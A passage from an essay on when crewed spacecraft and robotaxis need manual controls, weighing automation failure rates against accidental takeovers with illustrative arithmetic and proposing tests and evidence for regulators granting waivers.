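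A difficult landing does not always require a pilot. In November 1988, conventional automation landed Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, 3 metres from the runway's centreline in gusts of up to 20 metres per second. Two cosmonauts, Igor Volk and Alexei Leonov, had wanted to fly it by hand and had complained to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Buran's chief designer, Yuri Semyonov, said people should intervene only when the automation could not cope, but he was still defending manual control as a reserve. Buran never flew again, so its record consists of one landing.

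### When a manual path costs more than it saves

Manual controls add ways for things to go wrong. Somebody may knock a hand controller, or a switch may fail and signal a takeover that nobody requested. A frightened crew may interrupt an automatic landing that was going well. Whether the benefit of a manual path outweighs these risks depends on how often the automation fails.

Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails during a landing, *s* the share of those failures from which the crew can save the lander, and *q* the chance that an unnecessary or accidental takeover destroys a lander that was working. The manual path saves a fraction *ps* of all landings and loses a fraction (1 − *p*)*q*. These fractions are equal when *p* = *q*/(*s* + *q*).

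Suppose the crew can save half the landings in which the automation fails, but loses 2 in every 1,000 of the other landings by taking over needlessly.

| Automation fails in | Landers lost per 1,000 landings, without manual control | With manual control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 landing in 50 | 20 | 12 |
| 1 landing in 100 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 landing in 250 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 landing in 1,000 | 1 | 2.5 |

On these invented figures, manual control is worth having if the automation fails more than once in 250 landings. With better training, the crew might save 80% of the failures and lose only 1 lander in 1,000 by mistake, which would lower the break-even failure rate to about 1 in 800. A poorly trained crew that saves 20% and loses 4 in 1,000 would raise it to about 1 in 50. The warning about training time for Starship is therefore relevant to whether manual control would help at all.

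The calculation also explains why a waiver was easier to defend for Crew Dragon than it would be for Starship. A mature system may have passed the balance point, but a new one probably has not. Showing by flights alone that automation fails less than once in 250 landings would take about 750 successful landings, far more than any crewed spacecraft has made. Both sides therefore have to estimate *p* from indirect evidence, and a company that wants to omit manual controls benefits from a low estimate.

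Some events happen too fast for a person to react to, so a failing rocket triggers a launch abort automatically. Yet NASA requires that the crew and ground controllers also be able to start an abort, because they may have information that the automatic system lacks. Speed is a good reason to let the automation act first, but it doesn't rule out a manual control for slower-developing dangers.

Letting the crew cancel an automatic abort is harder to justify. Cancelling could save the mission and spare the crew a violent ride if a faulty sensor triggered the abort, but it would kill them if the rocket really were about to explode. NASA's exception for a catastrophic switch to manual control covers the exploding rocket in principle, but the crew may have no way of knowing whether the alarm is false. Designers therefore have to decide in advance when the cancel control should work and test whether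 crews can tell a false alarm from a real one.

### Cars without a steering wheel

A robotaxi passenger is a much weaker backup than an astronaut. She may be asleep, drunk or too young to drive, and she usually hasn't been watching the road. Even an alert driver needs several seconds to take over, and a passenger with a steering wheel would have had no warning that she might need it.

Many strangers would also have access to the controls. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each make 20 trips a day would make 7.3 million trips a year. If a passenger turned the wheel by mistake or as a joke on one trip in 100,000, that would happen 73 times a year. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by locking the controls, but they then work as an override only if someone can unlock them in time.

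There is a reasonable case for removing the steering wheel from a car whose fallback works without a driver. The case is somewhat weaker for today's robotaxis, because their partly learned software can be wrong with high confidence. A watching passenger might notice that the car was heading into floodwater, but she would not need to steer. She could press a button that made the car slow down and pull over, provided that the button worked independently of the software that had failed to recognise the water.

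Even a stop button needs careful design. If it stopped the car immediately, a nervous passenger could leave it standing in a fast lane, like the robotaxis in Wuhan. Pressing the button might instead make the car pull over, with a second, more deliberate action for an immediate stop. Testers would have to try both with the main computer frozen.

A steering wheel is also useful after a robotaxi has stopped, because roadside staff can get in and drive it out of the way. Without ordinary controls, they need a tow truck, a remote link or a portable controller that plugs into the car. The portable controller would be a manual path for trained people only, at walking pace. A thief or vandal could also use it to move the car, so it would need its own protection.

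American vehicle safety standards developed around cars with driver controls, so some makers of cars without them have needed exemptions. As with a NASA waiver, the regulator has to decide what to require in return for the missing controls. UN Regulation No. 157 offers little guidance because its takeover procedure assumes a driver in the seat. The global rules of June 2026 require a safety case, which could in principle cover a car without a steering wheel, but only if it accounts for everything a driver would have done.

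### What should replace the controls

A person at the controls can do several jobs, and a company that removes the controls should show what will do each of them instead. The tests below are suggestions based on NASA's requirements and on the failures of other vehicles.

| What a person could do | What has to do it instead | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the automation is confidently wrong | A monitor with its own sensors | The share of false perceptions it catches, and its false alarms |
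| Fly or drive after the main computer fails | A second controller with different software and a separate power supply | Landings or stops with the main computer disabled |
| Choose another place to land or stop | Hazard detection and a diversion plan | Runs in which the first and second choices are both blocked |
| Call off the manoeuvre | An abort or stop that bypasses the main software | Aborts from each height or speed, including the worst one |
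| Deal with the vehicle afterwards | Rescue or roadside staff | Time until the people are safe and the vehicle is out of the way |

The backup should work differently from the main system and have separate power, to guard against common-cause failures. NASA does not count emergency equipment, such as a launch escape system, towards the required failure tolerance, because that equipment acts only once the disaster has begun. For the same reason, a robotaxi's emergency button should not count as a second controller.

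The Russian Soyuz capsule has a fallback that works differently from its main system. If its main attitude control fails during re-entry, it can follow a ballistic path, falling without steering towards its landing site. The crew of the space station's Expedition 6 returned this way after a system failure. They survived but landed well short of the landing zone, and the capsule could not give the recovery teams an accurate position, so the crew had to fend for themselves until the teams found them. Engineers later added a location system, which worked when another Soyuz made a ballistic return at the end of Expedition 15.

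A company should also have to test its claim that people would make matters worse. It could run the same simulated landings twice, once with the automation alone and once with trained crews who are free to take over. An independent team should choose which faults to simulate.

The results would have to be adjusted for how often faults occur in real landings. Suppose the company simulates 100 landings with a fault and 900 without. The automation alone loses 40 landers, all after faults. With a crew, 25 are lost after faults and 2 more through needless takeovers, so manual control seems to save 13. But if real faults occur in only 1 landing in 100, then in 10,000 landings crews would save 15 landers after faults and lose 22 through needless takeovers. If faults occur in 1 landing in 50, crews would save 30 and still lose about 22. Two losses from needless takeovers are also too few for a reliable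 estimate of their rate, so the company would need many more fault-free runs before using such a result to justify a waiver.

Any waiver or exemption should apply only to the software, vehicle and conditions that the company tested. Cargo flights to a space station provide little evidence about landing on a 20-degree slope, and a robotaxi's record in dry Phoenix provides little evidence about stopping on ice. The company should have to make its case again when it retrains the controller or moves the vehicle somewhere new. Where possible, it should make its case before production starts, because adding a hand controller or a steering column to a finished design may be so expensive that no one would require it.
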